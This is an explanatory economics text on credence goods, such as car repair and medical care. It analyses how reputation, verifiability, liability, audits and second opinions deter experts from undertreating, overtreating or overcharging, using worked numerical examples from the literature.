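# Reputation and Verification as Remedies for Dishonest Experts

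## Why buyers cannot check expert advice, and what the two remedies are

Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one they needed. Car repair is a standard example. The seller, known as the expert, diagnoses the buyer's problem and usually also sells the solution. Doctors, financial advisers and taxi drivers in a city the passenger doesn't know are all experts, and so is an AI service that decides how much work a customer's request requires. Each can profit from knowing more than the customer. Two remedies for dishonesty have received most of the attention. Reputation makes dishonest experts lose future business, and verification lets someone check what the expert supplied or what the buyer needed.

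### Three ways to cheat a car owner

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a car with a leaking cooler. Sometimes a new gasket will stop the leak, but sometimes the whole cooler must be replaced, which costs much more. The driver does not know which repair the car needs. The mechanic finds out by inspecting it, and can then cheat in three ways.

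Undertreatment means supplying less than the buyer needs, so the problem stays unsolved. The mechanic fits a gasket when only a new cooler would have fixed the leak. The car may run for some days, but then it leaks again and the driver notices.

Overtreatment means supplying more than the buyer needs, in this case a new cooler when a gasket would have stopped the leak. The new cooler also stops the leak, so the driver has no reason to complain. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of new brake shoes, which work equally well whether or not the old pair had worn out.

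Overcharging means billing for a more expensive service than the one supplied. For example, the mechanic replaces the gasket but bills for a new cooler. The leak stops, and the driver sees a working car and a large bill, as would also happen if the mechanic had honestly replaced a broken cooler.

A customer may need either a cheap or an expensive service, and may receive either one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer goes home satisfied in three of these four cases. Only a customer who needed the expensive service and got the cheap one learns what they needed and what they received. In practice, even this signal is noisy. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last checkup can start to hurt, as Emons notes, and many diseases have no treatment that is sure to work. A failed repair is therefore some evidence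 of undertreatment, though occasionally weak, and a successful repair doesn't rule out overtreatment or overcharging.

The frauds also differ in what they waste. Undertreatment wastes the parts and labour, since the car still does not work. Overtreatment wastes the difference in cost between the cooler and the gasket. Overcharging at first only moves money from the driver to the garage, but it causes waste later, when drivers who expect to be overcharged put off repairs, pay for several opinions or stop going to garages.

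A driver could buy the diagnosis from one mechanic and the repair from another, which would remove much of the first mechanic's temptation to lie, but one seller can usually do both jobs more cheaply. When a diagnosis requires an invasive procedure, for example, a second one may cost more than any patient would pay. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, treat this bundling of information and service as the second essential feature of the problem, after the expert's superior knowledge.

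### Search, experience and credence goods

The term "credence good" comes from a classification that Phillip Nelson began in 1970. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). According to Chiu and Karni, the buyer of a credence good can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

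Reputation works differently for credence goods than for wine. Better wine is always worth more to drinkers, who can taste the difference and warn friends about a bad wine after one glass. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that the value of a credence good stops rising once the service is good enough. For example, a driver with a bad gasket gets the same use from a car with a new gasket as from a car with a new cooler. A driver who has been overtreated will therefore sincerely recommend the garage.

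Some economists use "credence good" for a different case, in which buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. The usual examples are organic vegetables, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. Dulleck and colleagues keep to the first meaning, in which buyers don't know what they need and may also be unable to tell what they received. Checking delivery would show whether the tuna was dolphin-friendly, but it wouldn't tell the driver whether the cooler needed work.

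Unchecked fraud also does harm by preventing trades. Akerlof (1970) shows this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars must sell at a single price, p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell at that price, so the average quality on offer is at most p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at no more than three quarters of p, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold. In a less extreme market, the best cars disappear first, and trade shrinks but does not stop.

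Akerlof concluded from this that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the loss of honest businesses that close because customers cannot tell them from dishonest ones.

Expert services fit this account with one difference. A used car's quality is settled before the sale and the seller only hides it, whereas a mechanic decides what to supply after the driver has handed over the car. This is worse in one way, because any mechanic can choose to cheat any customer. But it also leaves more room for a remedy, because the right incentive may well lead a mechanic who would otherwise cheat to do an honest repair, while no incentive can turn a lemon into a good car.

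Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Guarantees shift the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying the brand again. Licences and diplomas certify a level of skill. Guarantees work through liability, and brand names work through reputation. Licences and diplomas are a kind of verification, but they check the expert rather than the particular job.

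### What each remedy can reach

Reputation requires a record of an expert's past conduct and buyers who can respond to it by going elsewhere or not buying. A private record is a buyer's own past experience with an expert, while a public record also includes other buyers' experiences. Dulleck and colleagues chose private records for their laboratory market, reasoning that real consumers can be sure of their own experience but rarely observe how a seller has treated others. A private record is therefore more trustworthy, but it is nearly useless for a repair that a driver needs once in ten years, and a public record accumulates experiences much faster.

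In both kinds of record, buyers can only report what they noticed, so reputation is best suited to deterring undertreatment. Overtreatment and overcharging can at best show up as a pattern across many bills. Suppose half of all leaking cars need a new cooler, and one garage bills nine customers in ten for one. Someone who saw all of its bills would have reason to be suspicious, but would not know which customers the garage had cheated, or whether it had fitted the unnecessary coolers or only charged for them. An honest garage whose customers drive very old cars might also bill this often for coolers. Most public records do not include the bills.

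Verification can establish three facts: what the expert supplied, what the buyer needed, and whether the problem is now solved. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with everyday advice that covers the first two, which is to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. An old cooler in the trunk shows that the mechanic took one out. If the driver, or a friend who understands cars, can find the crack in it, it also shows that the car needed a new one. Most drivers can tell that the cooler was removed but not whether it needed replacing. Driving home shows them whether the problem is solved.

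In the economic literature, "verifiability" means only that the buyer can confirm and prove which service the expert supplied, so the expert must charge the price of that service. Proof matters because a customer who knows a bill is false but cannot convince a court has little protection. Some garages provide such evidence by handing over broken parts, and restorers of historic cars do so by photographing each step of the work, though the photographs don't show whether the car needed it.

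A buyer generally has to bring in another expert to learn what they need. In a third-party check, an auditor, inspector, insurer or second expert examines what the first expert supplied, what the buyer needed, or both. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that since 2016 German law has entitled patients to a free second opinion before certain operations that are especially open to abuse, including spinal surgery. A third-party check can cover more than verifiability, which lets the buyer confirm only what was supplied, but it costs more and its reliability depends on the second expert's competence and honesty.

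A remedy that blocks one fraud can lead the expert to commit another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a garage whose customers pay only if the car runs but cannot see what the garage did. The profitable fraud is to do the minor repair and bill for the major one, since fitting the expensive part would raise the garage's costs without raising the bill. If customers can ask for the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for the wrong repair, but it may fit expensive parts that nobody needs if it earns more on them. Overtreatment is therefore a problem mainly where something already prevents overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier theoretical model assumed either verifiability or a rule against undertreatment, and that this assumption determined which fraud the model was about.

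Verifiability alone therefore doesn't stop an expert from choosing the wrong treatment. Whether it can make the expert honest depends on prices. The theoretical argument that it can relies on equal mark-up prices, which give the expert the same profit on the cheap and the expensive service.

The rule against undertreatment is liability, which obliges the expert to solve the buyer's problem. Warranties work this way, and so, more loosely, does the law behind the Hippocratic oath. Liability is a useful benchmark for both remedies because it directly targets the one fraud that buyers notice, without requiring a bad reputation to spread or anyone to inspect the work. It does not directly address the other two frauds. It also depends on verification of the third fact, since a court must be able to establish that the problem persists and that the expert is to blame. For this reason, Balafoutas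 and Kerschbamer think liability may work better in theory than in practice. A car can run well when the driver collects it and show the old symptoms some weeks later. A longer warranty would cover that case, but it would also cover breakdowns with other causes and give the driver less reason to be careful.

The table sets out which fraud each arrangement can in principle reach directly, before any effect that works through prices.

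| Fraud | Verifiability | Third-party check of need | Private record | Public record | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | No | Yes | Yes, once the buyer has suffered it | Yes, and it can warn new buyers | Yes |
| Overtreatment | No | Yes | Only as a pattern over many visits | Only as a pattern across many buyers | No |
| Overcharging | Yes | Partly: it exposes a bill for more than the buyer needed | Only as a pattern over many visits | Only as a pattern across many buyers | No |

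No column has a plain "yes" in all three rows. A third-party check of need comes closest, and an inspector who checks both the need and the work supplied would cover all three. The obvious reason buyers do not always hire such an inspector is the expense.

### The standard market

Much of the later evidence comes from a small market that Dulleck and colleagues built for their experiment, or from variations on it. The expert can provide a cheap service, which costs them 2, or an expensive one, which costs them 6. Half of buyers need the expensive service, and no buyer knows whether they are in that half. The expensive service solves every buyer's problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. If the buyer and expert do not trade, each receives an outside option of 1.6.

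The expert first posts a price for each service, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to enter. If the buyer enters, the expert learns what the buyer needs, at no cost and without error, then supplies one of the services and charges one of the posted prices. The buyer has to accept both the service and the charge. The buyer earns the value received minus the price paid, and the expert earns that price minus the cost of the service supplied.

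The right service is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the expert 4 on average, so honest trade would create a surplus of 6. With prices of 5 and 9, for example, an honest expert would earn 3 per customer and the buyer would expect to keep 3. If both instead took their outside options, they would get 3.2 in total, so honest trade would gain them 2.8 per pair. Efficiency is the share of this gain that a market achieves, from 0 (no better than not trading) to 1.

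With the same numbers, undertreating a buyer saves 4 in costs but destroys 10 in value, a net loss of 6. Overtreatment wastes 4. Overcharging wastes nothing in itself but transfers the difference between the two posted prices from the buyer to the expert.

Without any safeguards, the expert can supply either service and charge either price, and buyers cannot recognise an expert they have met before. If both sides care only about their own money, the expert always earns the most from a buyer who enters by supplying the cheap service, which costs the expert 2, and charging the high price. Buyers who needed the cheap service are overcharged, and those who needed the expensive one pay the same price without getting their problem fixed.

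A buyer who foresees this expects to gain 5 minus the high price, because the cheap service solves the problem half the time. The buyer enters only if that gain is at least 1.6, the payoff from not trading, so the high price can be at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At a price of 3 the expert earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 the expert would get by not trading. The expert therefore posts a higher price, the buyer stays out, and the market breaks down.

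Finer prices would not fix this, because the expert needs a high price of at least 3.6 and the buyer will pay at most 3.4. If the expert always supplies the cheap service, trade creates a joint surplus of only 5 − 2 = 3, slightly less than the 3.2 the pair get without trading.

The margin is narrow, though, and Dulleck and colleagues chose the numbers so that standard theory predicts no trade without safeguards but full efficiency with either verifiability or liability. A fairly small amount of trust is enough to upset the first prediction. At a high price of 4, even a cheating expert earns 2 and so wants the business, and buyers will enter at that price if they believe that someone who needs the expensive service has at least a 12 percent chance of getting it. In the laboratory, some sellers were honest without any incentive, and the market did not collapse.

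## Theory: how verification can make an expert honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that, under certain conditions, verifiability alone makes a selfish expert honest, even if nobody finds out what the buyer needed. Their proof depends on what buyers can infer from the posted prices.

### Equal mark-ups

A price list written as {6, 10} charges 6 for the cheap service and 10 for the expensive one. In the standard market, these services cost the expert 2 and 6, so the mark-up on each is 4. If the bill has to match the work, an expert who cares only about money supplies whichever service has the larger mark-up, regardless of what the car needs.

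Suppose the expensive service has the larger mark-up. Every buyer then gets it and keeps 10 minus the high price. Buyers come only if they expect to keep at least 1.6, so the expert can charge at most 8 and earns at most 2.

If the cheap service has the larger mark-up, the expert gives it to every buyer instead. That service is worth only 5 on average, as in the market without safeguards, so buyers will pay at most 3 and the expert would do better not to trade.

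With equal mark-ups, the expert gains nothing from either mistake, so he supplies the right service. The buyer gets a working car and pays the average of the two prices. At {6, 10} that average is 8, which leaves the buyer 2 and the expert 4. At {7, 11} the buyer would keep only 1, so he would stay away.

| Prices | Mark-ups | What the expert would supply | Buyer expects | Expert would earn per customer |
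|---|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 10} | 4 and 4 | The service needed | 2 | 4 |
| {3, 8} | 1 and 2 | Always the expensive one | 2 | 2 |
| {3, 6} | 1 and 0 | Always the cheap one | 2 | 1 |
| {6, 8} | 4 and 2 | Always the cheap one | −1 | 4, but no buyer comes |

The buyer expects to gain 2 from each of the lists {6, 10}, {3, 8} and {3, 6}, so the expert bears the full cost of any waste. Unneeded coolers waste 4 for half of the buyers, or 2 per buyer on average, so the expert earns 2 less at {3, 8} than at {6, 10}. Failed cheap repairs waste 6 for half of the buyers, or 3 per buyer on average, so the expert earns 3 less at {3, 6}. Because buyers foresee the fraud and pay less, the expert earns the most by posting prices that remove the temptation to cheat.

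Changing the price list from {6, 10} to {6, 8} gives the cheap service the larger mark-up, so the expert would fit a gasket in every car. A buyer who understands this expects to lose 1 and stays out, even though an honest expert charging the lower prices would leave the buyer 3 instead of 2.

Competition changes who gets the gains but not how honest experts are. With four experts competing for four buyers, Dulleck and colleagues predict that most experts will post {3, 7}, which gives the expert 1 per customer and the buyer 5. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which studies AI models as experts, makes the same prediction. An expert who cut the high price to 6 would win no customers, because buyers would expect to get the cheap service every time and gain only 2. In the laboratory, though, few experts posted equal mark-ups.

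Mark-ups don't have to be equal if the expert is also liable for fixing the problem. A liable expert can't sell a gasket to a customer whose car needs a cooler, so the cheap service can safely have the larger mark-up, and {7, 9} or even {8, 8} works as well as {6, 10}. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in taxi fares. The meter shows what the driver supplied, the passenger pays on arrival, and the fixed starting charge makes picking up new passengers more attractive than taking the long way round.

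Dulleck and Kerschbamer also see signs of equal mark-ups in garages that charge a uniform hourly rate for standard job times, and in the fixed fees of insurance brokers and travel agents. Whether an hourly rate equalizes mark-ups in the right way depends on how busy the garage is. If customers are queueing, time spent on one car delays work on another, so the profit per hour has to be equal across jobs. If the mechanics are idle, the profit per job has to be equal, and the garage must earn as much on a fuse as on an engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that customers would accept such pricing, and suggest choosing an expert with a long queue.

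### What the argument assumes

Equal mark-ups remove the financial reason to cheat without giving experts a reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert who earns the same either way supplies the right service, and that everyone knows this. Slight guilt about supplying the wrong one would have the same effect. Without the assumption, buyers might believe that experts with equal mark-ups mistreat their customers anyway, and experts would then have no reason to post such prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that belief implausible. But any small advantage can decide which service an expert supplies. For example, a mechanic who wants to go home early may prefer the quicker repair.

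A more serious difficulty is that diagnosis takes effort. The standard market assumes it takes none, but a real mechanic has to spend time looking for the leak. At {6, 10}, a mechanic who skips the inspection and guesses still earns 4 and avoids the work. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, study markets where diagnosis takes effort that customers can't observe. They find that price competition conflicts with this effort, and that limiting price competition would make the market work better. So competition, which gives buyers {3, 7} when diagnosis is effortless, may lead to careless diagnoses when it requires effort.

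Buyers must also know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. If a garage has found a supplier that cuts the cost of the expensive service from 6 to 4, prices of {6, 10} give it a mark-up of 4 on the cheap service and 6 on the expensive one, so it will replace every cooler, though the buyer sees the same price list as before. Li, Ouyang and Zhang, in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, analyse an expert whose cost of a major repair may be high or low. They find that some overtreatment remains even with both verifiability and liability, but that adding verifiability to liability still helps because more major problems get fixed.

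For verification to keep an expert honest, the buyer must also pay the bill. A fully insured driver gets a working car for free at either {6, 10} or {6, 11}, so the driver has no reason to avoid the second list, where the garage earns 5 by replacing every cooler. The garage then no longer pays for its own waste. In medicine, side effects still give patients some reason to avoid unnecessary treatment. Few patients want chemotherapy they do not need, but, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, some may ask for extra massages.

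Differences between buyers matter when one expert has the market to itself. Suppose half the drivers have newer cars, which need a new cooler one time in five, and half have older cars, which need one four times in five. The garage does not know which drivers are which, but it can post two price lists and let them choose. Under {7, 11}, owners of newer cars expect to keep 2.2, while owners of older cars expect to lose 0.2. Under {3, 8}, where the garage always replaces the cooler, everyone keeps 2. Owners of newer cars therefore choose the first list and owners of older cars choose the second, so one older car in five gets a cooler when a gasket would have been enough. The garage earns 5 from newer cars and 2 from older ones, an average of 3.5. With a single honest list it would average at most 3.3, including the 1.6 it gets when the older cars stay away.

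In *Too Much or Too Little*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023) find overtreatment of this kind when buyers differ mainly in what the right service is likely to cost. If buyers differ mainly in how much they value a repair, experts undertreat some of them instead. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this to the computer trade, where warehouses sell a few models cheaply without advice, while specialist dealers charge more and help the customer choose. Competition between experts would remove both distortions.

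### Buyers who can refuse

In the standard market, buyers are also committed to accepting whatever the expert supplies. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argued that this assumption is unnecessary if the service is verifiable. Competing experts then charge close to cost, so a buyer gains nothing by going elsewhere. The honest outcome therefore remains the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from.

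Fong, Liu and Wright (2014), in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, reached a different conclusion about an expert whose client can reject the advice. They found that equilibria in which the expert gives fraudulent advice and clients get the wrong treatment exist whatever the costs and values. In some cases liability without verifiability does better than verifiability without liability. They also found that the presence of honest experts can make the dishonest ones cheat more. These results do not rule out an honest equilibrium alongside the fraudulent ones, but they mean that verifiability does not guarantee honesty.

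One way this can happen depends on how much harm each problem does. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) studies a client who can refuse any treatment and loses more from a serious problem than a minor one. Suppose an unrepaired leak costs the driver 5 if it comes from the gasket and 15 if from the cooler, and ignore the outside options. The two faults are equally likely, so the average leak costs the driver 10. A driver who had to accept the repair would agree to {8, 12}, and an honest garage would earn 6 on every car.

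A driver who can refuse will not pay 8 to avoid a loss of 5. The garage therefore has to cut its low price to 5, and equal mark-ups then give prices of 5 and 9 and a profit of 3. It can earn 4 by telling every driver that the cooler needs replacing and charging 10 for a new one. Drivers learn nothing from this advice, but the average loss that the repair prevents still justifies the price. The right to refuse has therefore made honesty less profitable than overtreatment.

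### Checking what the buyer needed

A third-party check of need does not depend on equal mark-ups, and it does not have to cover every job. Let *g* be the expert's extra profit from cheating on one job. An auditor checks a job with probability *a*, detects fraud in a fraudulent job with probability *d*, and imposes a penalty *F*. Cheating then adds *g* to the expert's profit and costs *a* × *d* × *F* on average, so a selfish expert stays honest if

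*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*.

At prices {4, 10}, the mark-ups are 2 and 4, so each unneeded cooler earns the garage an extra 2. If the auditor checks one job in ten and recognises four out of five unneeded coolers, the garage has an 8 percent chance of getting caught. The penalty must then be at least 2 / 0.08 = 25, more than six times the garage's mark-up on a cooler. If the auditor checks one job in twenty, the penalty must be at least 50. The penalty can include a fine, a lost licence and lost customers, but a small garage cannot lose more than it has. Once the required penalty exceeds that amount, only more frequent checks will help.

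This audit needs a smaller penalty when customers can see which service they got. If they could not see this at {4, 10}, the garage could fit a gasket and charge for a cooler, earning 8 instead of 2. The same audit would then need a penalty of 75 to offset the gain of 6. Moving the mark-ups closer together also lowers the penalty needed. At {5, 10} the garage gains only 1 from fitting an unneeded cooler, so a penalty of 12.5 is enough.

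False accusations weaken deterrence because they punish honest work too. If the auditor wrongly condemns a share *e* of the honest repairs it checks, the condition becomes *a* × (*d* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *g*. In the example, a false accusation rate of one in twenty raises the minimum penalty to about 26.7, and an honest garage loses about 0.13 per job on average. If the auditor condemns honest and dishonest work at the same rate, no penalty will deter fraud.

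Some types of fraud may be more likely to be checked than others. A driver whose car still leaks can ask for an inspection, so undertreatment may be checked nearly every time, and a penalty only slightly above the garage's gain can deter it. Overtreated drivers do not complain, so an auditor trying to find unneeded coolers has to choose jobs at random or look for garages that replace suspiciously many.

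Monitoring can reduce fraud without making the buyer better off. Hu and Lei also model a monitor who sometimes forces the expert to report the true diagnosis, without the client knowing when. In the earlier example, a driver loses 5 from a bad gasket and 15 from a bad cooler. Without monitoring, half of all cars get an unneeded cooler. If the monitor steps in half of the time, that share falls to a quarter. But a recommendation to replace the cooler is now more believable, so the garage can raise the price of a new one from 10 to about 11.7. Its profit rises from 4 to 5, and the driver gains nothing. Hu and Lei conclude that monitoring does not protect clients while the expert sets the prices. If someone else sets them, welfare is highest when the mark-ups are equal and the expert discloses everything.

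A buyer may also be able to check the advice before paying for the repair. In *Trust, but Verify*, Kim (2025) models a buyer who can buy as much information as seems worthwhile after hearing the recommendation. The penalty for a detected lie is the lost sale. Suppose the mark-up is 2 on a minor repair and 4 on a major one. When the problem is minor, the expert earns 2 from honest advice, or 4 from a lie that the buyer accepts. Lying stops being profitable once buyers reject at least half of the false recommendations, which is the deterrence condition with the lost mark-up of 4 as the penalty.

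Checks of this kind cannot remove all fraud, because if experts never lied, no buyer would pay to check, and lying would become profitable again. In Kim's model, just enough cheating persists to keep checking worthwhile. Kim also finds that buyers gain nothing when checking is free or too expensive to use. They gain when the cost is positive but below a certain limit, because the expert must then lower the price of the major treatment to persuade them to check instead of refusing it. With free checks, the expert can charge the full value of each repair and still be believed. Kim infers that cheap AI diagnostic tools will help consumers but that free ones would not. The conclusion about free tools assumes a single expert who sets the prices, and rivals would presumably compete away some of that expert's gain.

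### Second opinions

A second opinion is a check of what the buyer needs, bought from another expert. It matters most where the expert has to fix the problem but buyers cannot see what the expert did, so the remaining fraud is overcharging.

Suppose garages have to charge 4 for a gasket repair and 6 for a new cooler, and each visit takes time and trouble worth about 0.34 to the driver. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's conditions then allow an equilibrium in which garages bill for a cooler in 40 percent of the cases that need only a gasket. Drivers who are told at the first garage that they need a cooler accept three times in eight and otherwise try a second garage. A garage that is honest about a bad gasket earns a certain 2. One that lies earns 4 if the customer accepts, but half of these customers leave, so it also earns 2 on average. The risk of a second opinion limits the fraud without ending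 it, and many drivers go to the trouble of a second visit.

*Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) identifies a different outcome under free pricing. Suppose that garages compete until prices equal costs, and that each visit costs the driver 1. If every garage charged a flat 4, the average cost of a repair, nobody could overcharge, and the driver would pay 5 in all. But a rival could offer only gasket repairs and charge little more than 2. A driver who tried the rival first, and then a flat-price garage if necessary, would pay about 4.5 on average. The flat-price garages would be left with the cars that need coolers, and would have to charge 6.

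The market then splits into garages that repair gaskets and garages that replace coolers. A gasket specialist has no reason to lie, since a driver who hears that the cooler is broken will leave. Drivers get honest advice, but they pay 5.5 on average, because half of them need two diagnoses. Wolinsky's example is the backyard garage that does minor repairs while certified dealers do everything. With the costs of the standard market, this split can arise only if a visit costs less than 2. Where second visits are expensive, Wolinsky expects reputation to discipline experts more than search does.

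Refusing an expert's advice also leaves some serious problems untreated if there is no other expert to consult. Fong, Hu and colleagues note that buyers who cannot verify the service have to reject recommendations of serious treatment often enough to deter overcharging.

A contradictory second opinion also does not prove that the first expert lied. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, point out that a wrong recommendation can come from an inaccurate diagnosis as well as from fraud. Advisers do not always respond to the threat of a second opinion as the theory assumes. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, reported in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, advisers gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available, though the increase in bias was smaller when that opinion was good and easy to get.

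### Separate diagnosis, and the verifier's own incentives

Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the expert's gain from lying, so no audit is needed to deter it. A doctor who does not sell medicines, for example, earns the same whichever one the patient needs. But in the standard market, a separate diagnosis costing more than 2.8 would eliminate the entire gain from honest trade, so separation suits prescriptions better than surgery.

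A diagnostician paid a flat fee has no reason to lie, but also no reason to look carefully. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, study an expert whose diagnosis takes hidden effort and whose pay can depend only on what the customer reports about the result. If the cheap treatment fails, the customer has to wait for the expensive one. With a single expert, the right contract always achieves the best possible outcome if waiting does the customer no harm, but this holds in fewer cases as delay becomes more harmful. With separate agents for diagnosis and treatment, contracts can always achieve that outcome. Separation can therefore help with careless as well as dishonest diagnosis, if the diagnostician's contract rewards accuracy.

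The two agents must also be independent. Hu and Lei give the example of a diagnostic clinic that distorts its results to benefit pharmaceutical vendors. If a vendor pays the clinic for each referral, the conflict of interest returns. A second garage that hopes to win the repair may also mislead the customer, either by calling a correct diagnosis wrong or by agreeing that an unneeded cooler is necessary and offering to fit it for slightly less. A customer can reduce this risk by telling the second garage in advance that it will not get the job.

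Auditors must also be deterred from filing false reports. A garage facing a penalty of 25 would pay almost 25 for a clean report, so raising the penalty to deter fraud also raises the bribe an auditor can demand. If a supervisor repeats one audit in ten and always detects a false report, the auditor must stand to lose at least 250 to refuse such a bribe. If the garage chooses and pays the auditor, the hope of being hired again could be enough to produce a false report without a bribe.

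## Theory: when repeat business keeps an expert honest and when it fails

Auditors cost money and may take bribes, but customers can punish a dishonest garage themselves by taking their cars elsewhere. The garage then loses the profit on the repairs it would have done for them. Whether this keeps a selfish mechanic honest depends on how large that profit is, how soon it would come and how likely customers are to notice the fraud.

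### How much future business is enough

Suppose that cheating one customer gains the expert *g*, that customers notice the fraud with probability *d*, and that an expert they catch loses a profit of *π* in every later period. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period, so it is close to 1 for a patient expert. The lost profit is worth *π* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) today, and honesty pays if

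*d* × *π* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*, or equivalently *δ* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *dπ*).

Suppose a garage in the standard market charges 8 whichever service it supplies. It cannot overcharge, since there is only one price, and fitting an unneeded cooler would only raise its costs. Its only profitable fraud is undertreatment, which saves 4. An honest garage earns 8 − 4 = 4 per customer on average, 2.4 more than its outside option. If customers always notice that the car still leaks and then never return, honesty is at least as profitable as undertreatment when the discount factor is at least 4 / (4 + 2.4) = 0.625. At a price of 6, the honest garage earns only 0.4 more than its outside option, and the threshold rises to 4 / 4.4, or about 0.91.

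| Price of either service | Buyer keeps, if the garage is honest | Honest garage earns above its outside option | Threshold if buyers notice every failure | Threshold if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.625 | 0.77 |

Reputation therefore keeps an expert honest only if honest work earns a sufficient profit margin. A garage with a discount factor of 0.8 is honest at a price of 7 but not at 6, so a driver who understands this would rather pay 7 and gain 3 than pay 6 and expect to lose 1. If competition pushed the price down to 5.6, an honest garage would earn no more than its outside option, so it would not stay honest however patient it was.

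Reputation also does not deter fraud that nobody notices, as is usual with overtreatment and overcharging. If *d* is 0, the threshold is 1 however much the expert earns from later customers.

The length of a period matters too. A garage that values next year's money at 95 percent of today's has a discount factor of about 0.60 over ten years. If each driver relies on a private record and needs a repair once a decade, that is too low to keep the garage honest, even at a price of 8. With a public record, the next customer who knows about the leak may arrive tomorrow, so the discount factor is close to 1. It is lower if the garage is likely to close soon.

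### A known last customer

Suppose that a selfish mechanic will retire after serving twenty drivers, and that everyone knows this. The twentieth driver has no later business to withhold, so the mechanic would undertreat him. The driver foresees this and stays away. The mechanic then has nothing to lose by cheating the nineteenth driver, who stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier driver, so nobody ever hires the mechanic. If the retirement date is uncertain, no driver is known to be the last, so this reasoning cannot start, and the chance that the garage closes only lowers the discount factor.

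The unravelling also requires everyone to be sure that the mechanic is selfish. Suppose instead that three in four mechanics are honest by conviction, all mechanics charge 7 for either service, and every driver can see whether earlier repairs worked. The last driver now expects to keep 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.75, slightly more than the outside option of 1.6, so he comes. A selfish mechanic therefore has a reason to pass for an honest one. He still cheats the second-to-last driver, because that saves 4 and loses a final sale worth 3.4. But cheating the driver before that would put two sales at risk, worth about 5.1 together, so he repairs that car and all earlier ones properly and cheats only his last two customers.

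If there are enough periods left, a much smaller share of honest experts can have a large effect. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of this theory by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), illustrates this with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between a customized and a standardized product. Customers want the customized product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as low effort. Suppose they believe there is a 1 percent chance that the firm always makes a high effort. Customers who choose the standardized product must think low effort is more likely, so each time the firm makes a high effort, the probability they assign to its always doing so at least doubles. After six doublings the probability is at least 64 percent, and from then on customers choose the customized product. A patient firm that is not committed to high effort can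 therefore earn a good reputation by making a high effort for a while.

Customers in this example buy something even from a firm they distrust, so the firm has more chances to prove itself. But a driver who distrusts a mechanic stays away. Nobody then learns anything new about the mechanic, who has no way to win the driver back.

### An honest mechanic whom nobody hires

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a market in which a mechanic's desire to look good destroys all the gains from trade. A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. He and the customer both gain *u* from the right repair, lose a larger amount, *w*, from the wrong one, and get 0 if the customer stays away, so he can't profit from a customer by choosing the wrong repair. Each customer comes once. Before deciding whether to hire him, customers see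 which repairs he has done, but not what those cars needed.

If customers were sure of his preferences, they could all hire him and he would do the right repair every time. But suppose they think there is a small chance that he is a bad mechanic, who replaces every engine.

Suppose that chance is 1 percent, the customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic who does the right repair gives the customer 1. A bad one gives the customer 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. Customers therefore leave once they think the mechanic is more likely to be bad than honest.

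One tune-up would prove that the mechanic is not the bad type. A bad mechanic is twice as likely as an honest one to replace an engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Those odds start at 1 to 99. After six replacements in a row they are 64 to 99, and a customer would still come. After seven they are 128 to 99, and customers leave for good. An honest mechanic loses his customers this way only if the first seven all need new engines, which has a probability of 1 in 128.

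After six engine replacements, the mechanic's seventh customer also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 now but never works again. If he does a needless tune-up, he and the customer each lose 3, but he shows that he is not the bad type and can expect to gain 1 from every later customer. He does better with the tune-up if −3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*) > 1, which holds when his discount factor *δ* is above 0.8.

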